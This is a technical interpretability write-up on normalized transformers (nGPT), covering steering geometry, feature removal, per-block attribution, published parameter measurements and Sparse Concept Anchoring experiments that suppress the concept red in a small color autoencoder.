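Knowing that all hidden states have length one doesn't tell us where a feature is. Rotating all the states together preserves their lengths and the cosines between them, so unit length alone gives no reason to look for a concept along one direction rather than another. Finding it still takes labelled examples, a learned dictionary, or a training method that puts the concept in a chosen place.

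### Does nGPT have preferred axes?

The architecture of an ordinary transformer gives no reason to expect features to tend to lie along the coordinate axes, which would make the search easier by letting a researcher inspect the entries of h one at a time. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the argument. Applying a rotation matrix Q to everything that writes to the residual stream, and the inverse rotation to everything that reads from it, changes the model's weights but leaves its outputs exactly the same. The next weight matrix can absorb RMSNorm's gain, and the remaining normalization is compatible with the rotation because rotating a vector doesn't change its length.

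Most of nGPT passes the same test. Its Norm function has no gain, and rotation preserves the unit length of the weight vectors. The scaling vectors act on query and key coordinates, MLP units and vocabulary tokens, none of which are coordinates of the hidden state. The eigen learning rates are the exception. If D is the matrix with the entries of α on its diagonal, the attention update is

h ← Norm((I − D)h + D h_A)

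Unequal eigen learning rates create preferred axes, because rotation turns D into QDQᵀ, which usually has entries off the diagonal. For α = (0.2, 0.5) and a rotation of 45 degrees, its rows are (0.35, −0.15) and (−0.15, 0.35). A change in the first coordinate now affects the second, and no vector of eigen learning rates can reproduce that. Neighboring weights can't compensate for this, because I − D multiplies the running state itself, not a copy that a block reads.

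I would not expect them to help much in finding concepts.

Coordinates with nearly equal eigen learning rates α can still rotate among themselves with almost no effect. Features that persist longer could settle on coordinates where α is small, but that is no reason to expect each concept to occupy a single coordinate.

The model also performs about as well without this preference. When Loshchilov and colleagues replaced each vector α with a single number in a model with half a billion parameters, validation loss rose by only 0.22%, and average accuracy on other tasks went from 54.4% to 54.9%. A single number scales all directions equally, so this variant's residual stream has no built-in axes.

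Training can favor the coordinate axes even where the architecture doesn't, because Adam adapts its step to each parameter separately. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows this on a small matrix-recovery problem. Rotating the coordinates changed the matrix Adam found by about a third of its size, while plain gradient descent found the same matrix up to rounding error. A 2023 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports outliers in single coordinates of the residual stream in ordinary transformers. Since the architecture has no preferred axes, something in training must produce the outliers, and Adam is a plausible cause.

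nGPT also uses Adam, but no entry of a unit vector can exceed 1. *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) compares models with 3.6 billion parameters and finds that nGPT's dot products add up weak agreement across many coordinates, whereas an ordinary model's can come from a few large ones. The average correlation between the terms of a dot product was about 14 times higher in nGPT. If nGPT spreads its signals this widely, inspecting single coordinates will probably miss most features.

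### Steering as a change of angle

Let h and v be unit vectors at an angle θ. If we add c·v to h and rescale the result to length one, the new cosine with v is

cos θ′ = (cos θ + c) / √(1 + 2c cos θ + c²)

The numerator is the dot product of h + cv with v, and the denominator is the length of h + cv. For a state of length r, c/r replaces c. The table shows the effect on states that start at right angles to v.

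| c | Turn, length 1 | New cosine, length 1 | Turn, length 50 | New cosine, length 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 0.45 | 0.6° | 0.01 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 1.1° | 0.02 |
| 2 | 63.4° | 0.89 | 2.3° | 0.04 |
| 5 | 78.7° | 0.98 | 5.7° | 0.10 |

With c = 1, the long state has a cosine of 0.02 with v, which is less than two random directions typically have in 1,024 dimensions. The short state has already turned halfway to v. Increasing c also has diminishing returns much earlier for the short state, since doubling c from 1 to 2 turns it only another 18 degrees.

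Aparin and Gaintseva solve the equation the other way round, for the coefficient that reaches a chosen cosine γ:

c = r (γ √(1 − cos²θ) / √(1 − γ²) − cos θ)

Steering a state from a right angle to a cosine of 0.5 with the steering direction requires a coefficient c of 0.58 if the state has length 1, and 28.9 if it has length 50. In nGPT the length r is always 1, so a given c has the same immediate effect at every layer and for every token that starts at the same angle. Tokens that start at other angles need different coefficients, such as 0.47 from a cosine of 0.1 and 0.67 from −0.1. In an ordinary transformer, a researcher can correct for length by measuring r and multiplying c by it. The fixed length makes steering strengths easier to choose and compare, but any rotation it allows is also possible in an ordinary model.

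Steering a state strongly toward a concept direction v leaves less room in it for other information. The squared components of a unit vector along perpendicular directions add up to one, so a state with a cosine of 0.7 to v has 51% of its squared length left for everything else. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that this crowding damages ordinary models when steering preserves the state's length, and that a longer state could relieve it. nGPT can't use a longer state because it fixes the length at one. In an ordinary transformer, however, each block reads a normalized copy of the state, in which the concept takes up the same share whatever the original length. Extra length can therefore help only by making later updates rotate the state less.

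Rescaling the steered state also matters, because nGPT's blocks take h as input without normalizing it first. If adding v makes a state 1.4 times as long, attention still normalizes the state's query and key, but its value vectors become 1.4 times as long, so other tokens that attend to it receive more from it. In an MLP block, the inputs to SiLU would be larger. The next update returns the state to length one.

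### How later layers dilute the change

After steering, each nGPT update mixes the state with a new block output. Suppose that this output is at right angles to both the state and v, and that all entries of α are equal. The fraction of the component along v that survives one update is

(1 − α) / √((1 − α)² + α²)

Loshchilov and colleagues measured average α values of 0.25 for attention and 0.37 for the MLP in a 24-layer model. At these values, the two fractions are 0.949 and 0.862, so about 82% of the component survives each layer. Half is gone after three and a half layers, 13% remains after ten, and 0.8% remains after all 24. Their 36-layer model takes smaller steps, so 88% survives each layer, but almost the same amount, 0.9%, remains after all 36.

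Designers of earlier networks knew a version of this problem. *Transformers without Tears* (Nguyen and Salazar, 2019) recounts that when every layer multiplies the running state by a factor λ, an early contribution is scaled by the product of all later factors. This is a reason to keep λ at 1. nGPT uses 1 − α instead, and its rescaling only partly offsets the shrinkage of early contributions.

An ordinary transformer also dilutes old features, but it does so by adding to the state around them. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that the norm of GPT-2 XL's residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer. At that rate, a steering vector that later blocks leave unchanged keeps its length, but its share of the state halves in about 16 layers and falls to 12% of its original value after 48. nGPT seems to dilute an unchanged feature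 faster, although its rate comes from a calculation that assumes perpendicular outputs, while GPT-2 XL's growth rate was measured.

The assumption could easily fail. A block that detects the concept may write it again, and a trained model presumably does this for concepts it needs later. If v is poorly estimated, blocks would reinforce it less. Unequal eigen learning rates can also increase a feature's cosine without any block writing to it. If a weak feature lies on coordinates where α is 0.05 while α is 0.25 everywhere else, an update at right angles makes its cosine about 1.2 times larger.

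If the dilution is real, the effect of steering at one early layer should fade, and steering at several layers should work better. For example, a push of c = 1 raises the cosine from 0 to 0.71. One layer later, the cosine would be down to 0.58, and a further push of about 0.24 would restore it. Repeating that smaller push at every layer would keep the cosine at about 0.71.

### Removing a feature

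Suppression subtracts the component of h along v. If h has unit length and is at an angle θ to v, the remainder has length sin θ, so rescaling it to length one multiplies the remaining components by 1/sin θ.

| Cosine with v before removal | Length left | Factor on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.1 |

The rescaling hardly matters when the concept is a small part of the state, but when the concept dominates, the result is mostly noise. Suppose a state has a cosine of 0.99 with v and 0.1 with a second feature, and the rest, also about 0.1, consists of small unrelated components. After removal and rescaling, the second feature and the unrelated remainder each have a size of about 0.71, so the next block receives a strong feature that was barely present before, along with much larger unrelated components.

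In an ordinary transformer, the next block also amplifies what remains after a feature is removed, because it normalizes its input. But the running state stays short, so later updates quickly replace it. In nGPT, the researcher can choose whether to return the state to length one. If it is returned to length one, a perpendicular attention output with α = 0.25 turns it by 18 degrees, and most of what remained stays. If the state keeps its length of 0.14, the same output turns it by 67 degrees and refills it with information from the context, which may include the removed concept if other tokens carry it.

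Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, draw a similar distinction for small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. In their design, suppression moves the compressed state off the sphere, while weight ablation takes effect before normalization, which then redistributes what is left in a way they consider unreliable. They also warn that unusually small values before normalization could reveal which inputs contained the removed concept. If a state had length one before the removal, the remaining length gives the exact size of its cosine with the removed direction, so a remaining length of 0.14 means that the cosine was 0.99 or −0.99.

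Removing a direction v from a whole model takes more than one projection, because later blocks can add it back. In an ordinary transformer, a researcher can project v out of the embeddings and every block's output. The residual stream is the sum of these vectors, so it stays orthogonal to v when they all are.

nGPT's unequal eigen learning rates break this guarantee. Take v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), h = (0, 0, 1) and a block output of (0.71, −0.71, 0), so that neither h nor the output has any component along v. With α = (0.2, 0.5, 0.2), the update gives (0.14, −0.35, 0.8), which has a cosine of −0.17 with v after rescaling. The guarantee holds again if all entries of α are equal, or if v lies along a single coordinate axis. That is a practical argument for placing a concept on an axis during training, as Fraser and Wielopolski do.

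### Tracing a hidden state back to its blocks

Researchers often want to know which blocks produced a given output. In an ordinary transformer, the last hidden state is the embedding plus all block outputs, and the final normalization divides the whole sum by one number. nGPT allows a similar decomposition. Let b_k be the normalized output of block k, and let n_k be the length of the state just before the rescaling in that update. If each α_k is a single number, then after K updates

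h_K = w_0 h_0 + w_1 b_1 + … + w_K b_K

w_j = α_j (1 − α_{j+1}) … (1 − α_K) / (n_j n_{j+1} … n_K)

The embedding's weight w_0 has the same form, with the product of all the factors 1 − α_k in the numerator and the product of all the lengths in the denominator. If α is a vector, the formula holds for each coordinate separately. Each block's direct contribution to a token's logit is the dot product of the block's term with the token's output embedding, multiplied by the token's entry in s_z.

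For example, take one attention update with α = 0.25 and one MLP update with α = 0.37, with the embedding and both outputs at right angles to one another. The weights are 0.82 for the embedding, 0.27 for attention and 0.51 for the MLP. If attention returns a vector with a cosine of 0.6 to the embedding for another token, the length n_1 rises from 0.79 to 0.92 and the attention weight falls to 0.23, although α is the same. An eigen learning rate therefore doesn't fully determine how much a block contributes.

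A 24-layer nGPT has 48 such divisors, and they differ between tokens. *ResiDual* (2023) notes that in the original transformer, with N blocks, the output of block k passes through N − k further normalizations, compared with one in a pre-norm model. For a single text, one can record the divisors and treat them as constants. Treating them as constants becomes a problem when one asks what would have happened if a block had written something else, since that changes its own divisor and potentially every later one. Later blocks would also respond to the change, as they do in an ordinary transformer.

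nGPT does make the size of each step more predictable. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) measures how much a layer depends on a block by the block output's share of the variance after the addition. The corresponding share of squared length in nGPT, for perpendicular outputs, is 10% for attention with α = 0.25 and 26% for an MLP with α = 0.37, at any depth. In an ordinary transformer where the embedding and all outputs have equal length, the share would fall from 50% at the first block to 2% at the forty-eighth.

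### Does a fixed length make a model transparent?

Normalization leaves all the information in a hidden state in its direction, but the entries of the unit vector don't necessarily show how much each coordinate contributes to the meaning. In an nGPT with a single number for each α, the entries depend on a choice of axes that has no effect on what the model does. For example, rotating the state (1, 0) by 45 degrees changes its entries to (0.71, 0.71), but the model gives the same answers if its weights are rotated to match.

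Normalization alone doesn't make a transformer transparent. The blocks of ordinary transformers already read normalized vectors, yet researchers still need probes, dictionaries and interventions to interpret these models. Normalization also doesn't remove superposition, because scaling a sum of overlapping features to length one doesn't separate them.

When hidden states have a fixed length, two that point the same way are identical, which can matter for some tasks. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) put a transformer's hidden states on a sphere. This sped up learning on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, but failed on permutations of five objects. Apart from the sphere, that model has little in common with nGPT.

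A model can get around the restriction by using an extra dimension. Any vector x, however long, corresponds to a unit vector with one more entry:

(x, 1) / √(1 + |x|²)

Appending a 1 to the vector (3, 4) and rescaling to unit length gives (0.59, 0.78, 0.20), while (30, 40) becomes (0.60, 0.80, 0.02). The last entry encodes the original length, although large lengths become hard to tell apart. This uses one dimension out of perhaps a thousand, and the normalization constraint allows nGPT to learn such a code.

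The model could still vary its confidence by context in a similar way. Suppose one direction is orthogonal to every output embedding. A state with a cosine of 0.8 to this direction has only 0.6 of its length left for the other directions, so all its logits are 0.6 times what they would otherwise be. With a logit scale of 60, a cosine lead of 0.3 would give a logit lead of 10.8 instead of 18, making the prediction less confident.

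Scaling vectors can't represent magnitudes that vary with context by themselves, because they are the same in every context. The model would also need something like an extra dimension, although Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) state in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* that the learned scales ensure no loss in expressivity. The scales do change during training. Loshchilov and Ginsburg observed the average logit scale growing roughly logarithmically in a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens.

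Some magnitudes still vary in nGPT, which normalizes the combined output of all attention heads, not the output of each head, and leaves the length of the value vectors free. One head can therefore contribute more than another, and one token's value vector can contribute more than its neighbor's. MLP units can also contribute unequally. A researcher who measures only the angles between hidden states and weight vectors would miss these differences, and would have to look for any stored length among the feature directions.

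## Measurements inside trained normalized transformers

The best test of these predictions would be to train probes or sparse autoencoders on an nGPT and on an ordinary model of the same size, steer both models, and compare the results. Several arXiv searches and one web search on December 6, 2026 found no such comparison. They also found no sparse-autoencoder, steering, or circuit studies of any nGPT-style language model. Circuit studies trace the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation.

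The closest match was *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (2026), which puts an nGPT block on top of another language model to study the geometry of emotions in sentence embeddings. Contrastive training shapes those embeddings, so they are weak evidence about the directions that form when an nGPT learns to predict text. The small transformer in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* is too different from nGPT to provide that evidence.

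Most published measurements of nGPT are statistics about its parameters. The main ones come from Loshchilov and colleagues, who compared nGPTs of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters with ordinary models of the same sizes. They found reasonable evidence that nGPT's parameters are better conditioned and easier to read, but they didn't test whether human concepts are easier to find.

### Embeddings

Token embeddings vary considerably in length in the ordinary models, but in nGPT they all have length one by design, so it is more informative to compare how they spread over directions. Loshchilov and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix, which measure how much the embeddings vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. For input embeddings, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues was higher in the ordinary models, especially at 1 billion parameters,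 which means nGPT's input embeddings are spread more evenly over the available directions.

The normalized transformer still doesn't spread its token embeddings uniformly over the sphere. If it did, almost all pairs of embeddings would have dot products near 0, but the measured distribution indicates clusters. Loshchilov and colleagues suggest that the clusters may reflect natural patterns in language. That is plausible, but they don't report which tokens each cluster contains, so we can't tell whether the clusters correspond to concepts.

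Dot products between embeddings tended to be higher in the ordinary models, but longer embedding vectors alone could cause this, so it doesn't mean that their embeddings are closer in angle.

### Condition numbers and rank

A matrix stretches some directions more than others. Its singular values are the stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and its condition number is the largest factor divided by the smallest. A matrix that stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1 has a condition number of 2. If the second factor is 0.002 instead, the condition number is 1,000, and the matrix almost erases the second direction. Its rank, the number of directions it preserves, is still formally two but in practice close to one.

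The ordinary models' attention matrices had much higher condition numbers than nGPT's. A high condition number shows only that a matrix nearly eliminates at least one direction, so Loshchilov and colleagues also examined all the singular values in the third and fourth layers. In those layers, the ordinary model's attention matrices seemed to have fallen to a lower rank, which could reduce how much the attention blocks can learn.

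Unequal vector lengths alone can produce a high condition number. A matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 100) has a condition number of 100, which falls to 1 when both rows are scaled to length one. The rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) give a condition number of about 200 because they point in nearly the same direction, and normalizing them barely changes it. To distinguish these causes, Loshchilov and colleagues normalized the ordinary models' matrices after training. The condition numbers fell but stayed above nGPT's, so the vectors in the ordinary matrices also overlap more in direction.

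Weight decay may have contributed to this difference along with the sphere, since the ordinary models used weight decay and nGPT did not. Loshchilov and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald that weight decay lowers the rank of attention layers. Training an ordinary model without weight decay would help separate the two effects.

It's also unclear whether higher rank helps interpretability. Better conditioning is good for learning, but a well-conditioned attention head may use all 64 of its dimensions, which could make it harder to describe than a head that reads only five directions.

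### How closely weights match hidden states

Shigida and colleagues trained their own nGPTs and measured how closely the changes that training makes to the weights align with the hidden states. They express this alignment as an exponent p. For a matrix that reads a hidden state with d dimensions, the typical cosine between the state and the change in a weight vector is about d^(p−1). Their 12-layer model, a variant of nGPT with rescaled learning rates, has 1,224 dimensions, so an exponent of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.03, as for unrelated vectors, and an exponent of 1 corresponds to perfect alignment.

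The exponents were briefly much higher at the start of training and later settled at about 0.5 to 0.6, which correspond to cosines of roughly 0.03 to 0.06. So on average, the learned changes align with the hidden states hardly more than they would by chance.

That average is still compatible with recognizable features. If one weight vector in a hundred had a cosine of 0.5 with a hidden state and the others were unrelated to it, the root-mean-square cosine would again be about 0.06. Finding such matches requires looking at individual vectors and the texts that activate them.

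### Eigen learning rates

The learned values of α determine how far each block moves the hidden state toward its output. Loshchilov and colleagues report these averages:

| | 0.5 billion parameters, 24 layers | 1 billion parameters, 36 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| MLP | 0.37 | 0.32 |

All four values are well above the starting value of 0.05, but the steps are still modest. Loshchilov and colleagues suggest that the MLP's values could be larger because the MLP blocks, which have more parameters than the attention blocks, make better predictions, but the averages alone can't confirm this.

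A larger α doesn't always move the hidden state further, because the movement also depends on the angle between the hidden state and the block's output. An MLP output 10 degrees away from the hidden state turns it by only 3.7 degrees at α = 0.37, compared with the 18.4 degrees calculated earlier for an output at a right angle and α = 0.25. Comparing the contributions of the two blocks would therefore also require measuring these angles on real text.

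The averages were stable across learning rates but rose with longer texts and more training tokens. Shigida and colleagues varied the depth from 8 to 128 layers and found that the average α fell roughly with the square root of the number of layers, so a model 16 times as deep takes steps about a quarter as large. By this rule, going from 24 to 36 layers should reduce the averages from 0.25 to 0.20 and from 0.37 to 0.30, which fits the values in the table fairly well, although the larger model is also wider.

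Smaller steps in deeper models matter for steering because they slow the dilution of early changes. Suppose again that every block output is at right angles to both the state and the steering direction. If the 24-layer averages shrank with the square root of depth, about 4% of a change made at the first layer would survive 128 layers, compared with practically none if the averages stayed the same.

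Shigida and colleagues also report that α varies greatly across blocks and coordinates, so a calculation from the averages can be far off for a feature that lies mainly on slow or fast coordinates. To predict how long a steering vector lasts in a particular nGPT, a researcher should use the full α vectors, which are easy to read from the model.

### Scaling vectors

Scaling vectors make nGPT harder to interpret, because two MLP units with the same cosines can produce different outputs. Loshchilov and colleagues tested how much these vectors affect performance by training variants with 0.5 billion parameters on about 52 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on five tasks and the change in validation loss relative to the full model's loss of 2.252.

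| Attention and MLP scales | Logit scale | Eigen learning rates | Accuracy | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | Learned vector | Learned vectors | 54.44% | none |
| Learned vectors | One learned number | Learned vectors | 53.69% | +0.20% |
| Fixed at 1 | Learned vector | Learned vectors | 53.63% | +0.20% |
| Fixed at 1 | One learned number | Learned vectors | 53.37% | +0.40% |
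| Single learned numbers | One learned number | Single learned numbers | 53.61% | +0.62% |

The fourth row is the simplified version mentioned earlier, which is about one percentage point less accurate than the full model. That difference may be partly noise, because another variant, with only the MLP scales fixed, scored higher than the full model (55.51%) despite a slightly higher loss. The losses are probably more reliable than the accuracies, and they show a small but real benefit from the learned scales.

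This is the original paper's most useful result for interpretability. With the MLP scales fixed at 1, every unit applies the same function to its cosines, so researchers can compare units directly. Fixing the scales does little harm at this model size, but nobody seems to have published the same test on a much larger nGPT.

In models that keep the learned scales, their values need careful interpretation, because models with very different scales can perform almost equally well. Loshchilov and colleagues interpret the scale on SiLU's input as a measure of how nonlinear the function is. In the full model, the two MLP scales averaged about 1.1 and 1.2. When the scales could change faster during training, they ended at 2.75 and 11.2, and the loss was only 0.05% higher. In a run that started them near 0.03, they stayed there, which leaves SiLU almost linear for typical inputs, and the loss rose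 by 0.92%. The scales therefore seem to reflect the training settings at least as much as what the task requires.

The scales for queries and keys averaged about 1.5, with many values close to zero, so some coordinates barely affect the attention scores. Loshchilov and colleagues take this as a sign that attention is sparse, but a head could ignore half of its coordinates and still spread its attention over many tokens. A researcher studying what a head compares could skip the coordinates with near-zero scales.

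### Confidence and the logit scale

The logit scaling vector, s_z, controls how sharply the model distinguishes between tokens. Its average was 60.8 in the full model above, and higher in larger models and after longer training. In the 8-billion-parameter nGPT, Loshchilov and Ginsburg found that, after an initial phase, the average grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount.

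This growth makes the model more confident even if the angles don't change. If the right token leads a competitor by 0.1 in cosine and both have the same scale, the model assigns it about 20 times the competitor's probability at a scale of 30 and about 400 times at a scale of 60.

An ordinary transformer can also raise its confidence by lengthening its output embeddings, but this part of the model's confidence is easier to track during training in nGPT. Confidence in a particular context still depends on the hidden state.

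The logit scale also changes the effect of steering. If a steering vector raises a token's cosine by 0.05, the token's logit rises by 1.5 at a scale of 30 and by 3 at a scale of 60. A steering strength chosen for an early version of a model may be too high for a later one, even if the hidden state turns by the same angle.

The average s_z is only a rough measure of confidence. When Loshchilov and colleagues changed its starting value and how fast it could adapt, the final average ranged from 23.6 to 106.1. The alternatives all had a higher loss, by 1.06% to 3.12%, so the models also differed in quality. Still, the average is useful for comparing the confidence of two nGPTs only if they used the same training settings.

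The scale also multiplies the gradient that flows back from the logits into the rest of the network, so its growth strengthens the training signal even when the learning rate stays the same. Loshchilov and Ginsburg now divide the average scale out of this gradient while leaving the logits unchanged. In preliminary experiments, this caused no visible loss of performance.

### Do hidden states collapse into clusters?

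The clusters in the embeddings exist before the model reads any text. Attention can create a different kind by making the hidden states within one text more alike. Each attention block mixes information from several tokens, and repeated averaging tends to pull their hidden states together. If all the hidden states became identical, a failure called representation collapse, the model would have to make the same prediction at every position.

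In *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025) analyzed how nGPT and five other normalization schemes affect this process, treating tokens as points moving on a sphere. Their main theorem applies to a drastically simplified transformer that has no MLPs and in which each token's query, key and value equal its hidden state. In this setting, nGPT's tokens almost surely converge to a single point from a random start.

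nGPT moves its tokens quickly in the first layers. At that stage they are nearly at right angles, so they mostly cancel out when attention averages them. The average of 100 unrelated unit vectors has a length of only about 0.1. A pre-norm model in this simplified setting adds the short vector as it is, while nGPT first stretches it to length one.

The schemes also differ once the tokens are close together. If attention returns roughly the center of the cluster, nGPT's update multiplies each token's distance from that center by 1 − α. With α = 0.25, about 6% of the distance remains after ten layers. In a pre-norm model, the growing residual stream slows this contraction. Karagodin and colleagues calculate that the gap between the tokens' cosine and 1 is inversely proportional to the square of the depth, so doubling the depth still leaves a quarter of the gap.

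Their simulations with random weights showed the same pattern, with nGPT moving faster at first and collapsing sooner than the pre-norm model. But these simulations weighted the old hidden state and the attention output equally, which corresponds to α = 0.5 in nGPT's formula. That is about twice the average α that attention blocks learn, so the simulations probably exaggerate the speed.

Other work makes a single cluster seem less inevitable. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the randomness of untrained weights and proves that two tokens can instead settle at opposite points of the sphere. In its simulations, such arrangements also persisted with more than two tokens. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) explains that even in the simplified theory, tokens can spend a long time in several clusters before the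 clusters merge. Rigollet considers these states desirable because they preserve differences between tokens.

The evidence from trained models comes from ordinary transformers. Rigollet shows that the dot products between normalized tokens move steadily closer to 1 from the input to layer 48 in ALBERT, an older language model that reuses the same weights in every layer. These repeated weights match the theory's assumptions more closely than nGPT's weights, which are separate for each layer.

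The hidden states of a trained nGPT can't collapse completely, because the model predicts different words at different positions. A few separate clusters would help a linear probe. Karagodin and colleagues trained no models, so it remains open whether nGPT's hidden states form such clusters and whether the clusters match concepts. Measuring the cosines between hidden states at each layer would answer the first question, and comparing the clusters with labelled texts would answer the second.

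## Experiments that place a concept at a chosen direction

Researchers can choose a direction for a concept in advance and train the model to place it there, instead of searching for the concept in a trained model. Fraser and Wielopolski's method for this, Sparse Concept Anchoring, uses a unit hypersphere, partly following nGPT. A few labelled examples pull one concept toward the chosen direction, and training determines where everything else goes. Fraser and Wielopolski tested the method in small autoencoders, and in 2026 Fraser applied it to a small normalized transformer.

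Researchers place a concept at a chosen direction because a search for its direction can be incomplete. According to *SCA2*, the code repository for the transformer project, a concept may be split across several directions, and a search may find only some of them. If a probe finds one direction for deception and a researcher suppresses it, others may still work. Fraser and Wielopolski add that networks settle into a structure early in training and become hard to reshape later, which is a reason to place the concept from the start.

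### The loss terms

The encoder turns an input x into a vector z, and the next layer rescales z to length one:

h = z / |z|

The decoder sees only h and produces a reconstruction y. The training loss is

|x − y|² + λ₁ · separation + λ₂ · (first concept term) + λ₃ · (second concept term) + …

The first part measures how badly the network reconstructs its input, and each λ sets the strength of another term. The unit length needs no term of its own because the rescaling layer enforces it exactly. The remaining terms depend only on the direction of h:

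| Term | Formula | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Average of (h_i · h_j)¹⁰⁰ over pairs in a batch | All examples | Pushes near-duplicates apart |
| Anchor | 1 − h·v | Labelled examples | Turns h toward the direction v |
| Subspace | Sum of squared entries of h outside the chosen dimensions | Labelled examples | Moves h into those dimensions |
| Anti-anchor | max(0, h·v) | All examples | Turns h away from v, up to a right angle |
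| Anti-subspace | Sum of squared entries of h inside the chosen dimensions | All examples | Clears those dimensions |

The high exponent limits separation to states that almost coincide. Two states with a cosine of 0.99, about 8 degrees apart, contribute 0.37, while two with a cosine of 0.9, about 26 degrees apart, contribute only 0.00003. The subspace term is for concepts that a single direction can't represent, such as hue, which is circular.

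Some of these terms conflict. For example, if v = (1, 0, 0, 0) and the state is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), the anchor loss is 0.4 and the anti-subspace loss for the first dimension is 0.36. Turning the state all the way to v lowers the anchor loss to 0 but raises the anti-subspace loss to 1. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore changed the terms' weights during training. In the models that use both terms, a strong anti-subspace term first clears the dimension, and the anchor term takes over at around step 200 of 1,500. They found no good set of fixed weights for any of their experiments, even the simpler ones.

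### A color autoencoder

The test concept was red. The autoencoder takes a color as three numbers between 0 and 1 for red, green and blue, compresses it to four dimensions, and is trained to reproduce the original color. The encoder and decoder each have one hidden layer of 16 units, and the whole model has 263 parameters.

Representing a color's three RGB values on a sphere takes four dimensions, because a four-dimensional vector of fixed length can vary in only three independent ways. The network also has to encode brightness as a direction. Bright red (1, 0, 0) and dark red (0.5, 0, 0) point the same way in color space, but the network must place them at different points on the sphere.

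The training set contained 512 colors, from eight levels of each primary, and the network saw 96,064 random draws from it. Each draw received the label "red" with probability

0.08 · [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

where r, g and b are the amounts of red, green and blue. This gives 8% for pure red, 0.8% for orange and 0.03% for yellow. On average, 83 draws per run received the label, or about 0.09%.

That percentage makes the supervision look scarcer than it was. Each color came up about 188 times, so pure red received around 15 labels, which is plenty for a network this small. The labels were also noisy. Most of them fell on neighbors of pure red, and pure red had no label in 92% of its appearances, yet all 60 runs placed red at the intended direction.

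The main suppression experiment used about 108 additional labels to confine vibrant colors to the first two dimensions, where the hues formed a color wheel. This constraint made the states easier to visualize, but suppression also worked without it.

### Suppressing red

Suppression projects the red direction v out of the compressed state. Pure red sits almost exactly at v, so hardly anything remains, and the decoder has to produce a color from its biases, the constants it adds at each layer. Fraser and Wielopolski assume that this color would be middle gray, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The error, averaged over the three channels, would then be

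[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] / 3 = 0.25

In the selected model, the error for red rose from 0.000 to 0.284. The errors for lime, cyan, purple, black, gray and white were unchanged to two decimal places.

The 0.25 that Fraser and Wielopolski call a theoretical bound is only an estimate, and the measured error exceeds it. The decoder returned a dark gray. A neutral gray with a brightness of 0.08 would produce an error of 0.284, which is consistent with the measured error. In two of their other setups, the error for red was 0.23 and 0.21. Suppression destroyed red each time, but the decoder's biases, which nobody had chosen, determined the color that replaced it.

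The effect on colors near red is a better test of the geometry. Suppression moves a state by a distance equal to its cosine with v. If the decoder is roughly linear over that distance, the squared error should grow with the square of the cosine. To check this, Fraser and Wielopolski defined a similarity to red that falls from 1 to 0 over 90 degrees of the color wheel, with corrections for saturation and brightness. The squared similarity explained most of the variation in error, with an R² of 0.95 ± 0.02 across the 60 runs and 0.99 in the selected model. Suppression in these networks therefore has quite predictable side effects, which mostly fall on colors that resemble red.

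### Why deleting red also deleted cyan

Weight ablation, the permanent method, acts before the rescaling layer. The model therefore rescales what remains of a red state to length one, which moves red to a different point on the sphere.

Fraser and Wielopolski assume that the decoder then returns a random color, with r, g and b spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of (1 − r)² is 1/3, and so are the averages of g² and b², so the expected error is

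(1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 1/3

In the model with only attractive terms, ablation raised the error for red by 0.33, close to this value, but it also raised the error for cyan by 0.34.

The anchor had put red at the positive end of the dimension, and cyan, which lies opposite red on the color wheel, had settled near the negative end. Setting the dimension to zero erases both. Suppression spared cyan because Fraser and Wielopolski applied it only to states with a positive cosine to v. The plain projection formula would have removed cyan's component as well. *Experiment 2.8*, one of the project's public notebooks, notes this difference between acting on a direction and deleting a whole dimension.

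*Experiment 2.8* added an anti-anchor term to remedy this by pushing all colors away from the negative end, but the results were worse. The negative end emptied, while various pinks, grays and greens moved into the half of the sphere around red. Ablation raised the median error over all colors from about 0.00001 to 0.044 and made most grays far too bright.

*Experiment 2.9* therefore added a fifth dimension and extra layers so the network could bend its arrangement of colors enough to satisfy all the terms. *Experiment 2.10* dropped the anti-anchor term and used the anti-subspace term to clear the dimension. Ablation then left most other colors intact, but it removed red only weakly, with a maximum error of 0.073.

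The published version combines the anchor with both repulsive terms. Its network has five dimensions and two hidden layers of ten units on each side. *Experiment 2.9.1* gives the selected model's errors by color. The similarities in the table come from Fraser and Wielopolski's formula.

| Color | Similarity to red | Increase in error, suppression | Increase in error, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.00 | 0.213 | 0.343 |
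| Orange | 0.67 | 0.128 | 0.143 |
| Pink | 0.67 | 0.103 | 0.124 |
| Yellow | 0.33 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Magenta | 0.33 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Ablation now removes red and leaves cyan intact. It also degrades orange and pink, which is reasonable for a graded concept of redness but undesirable if the aim is to delete only pure red.

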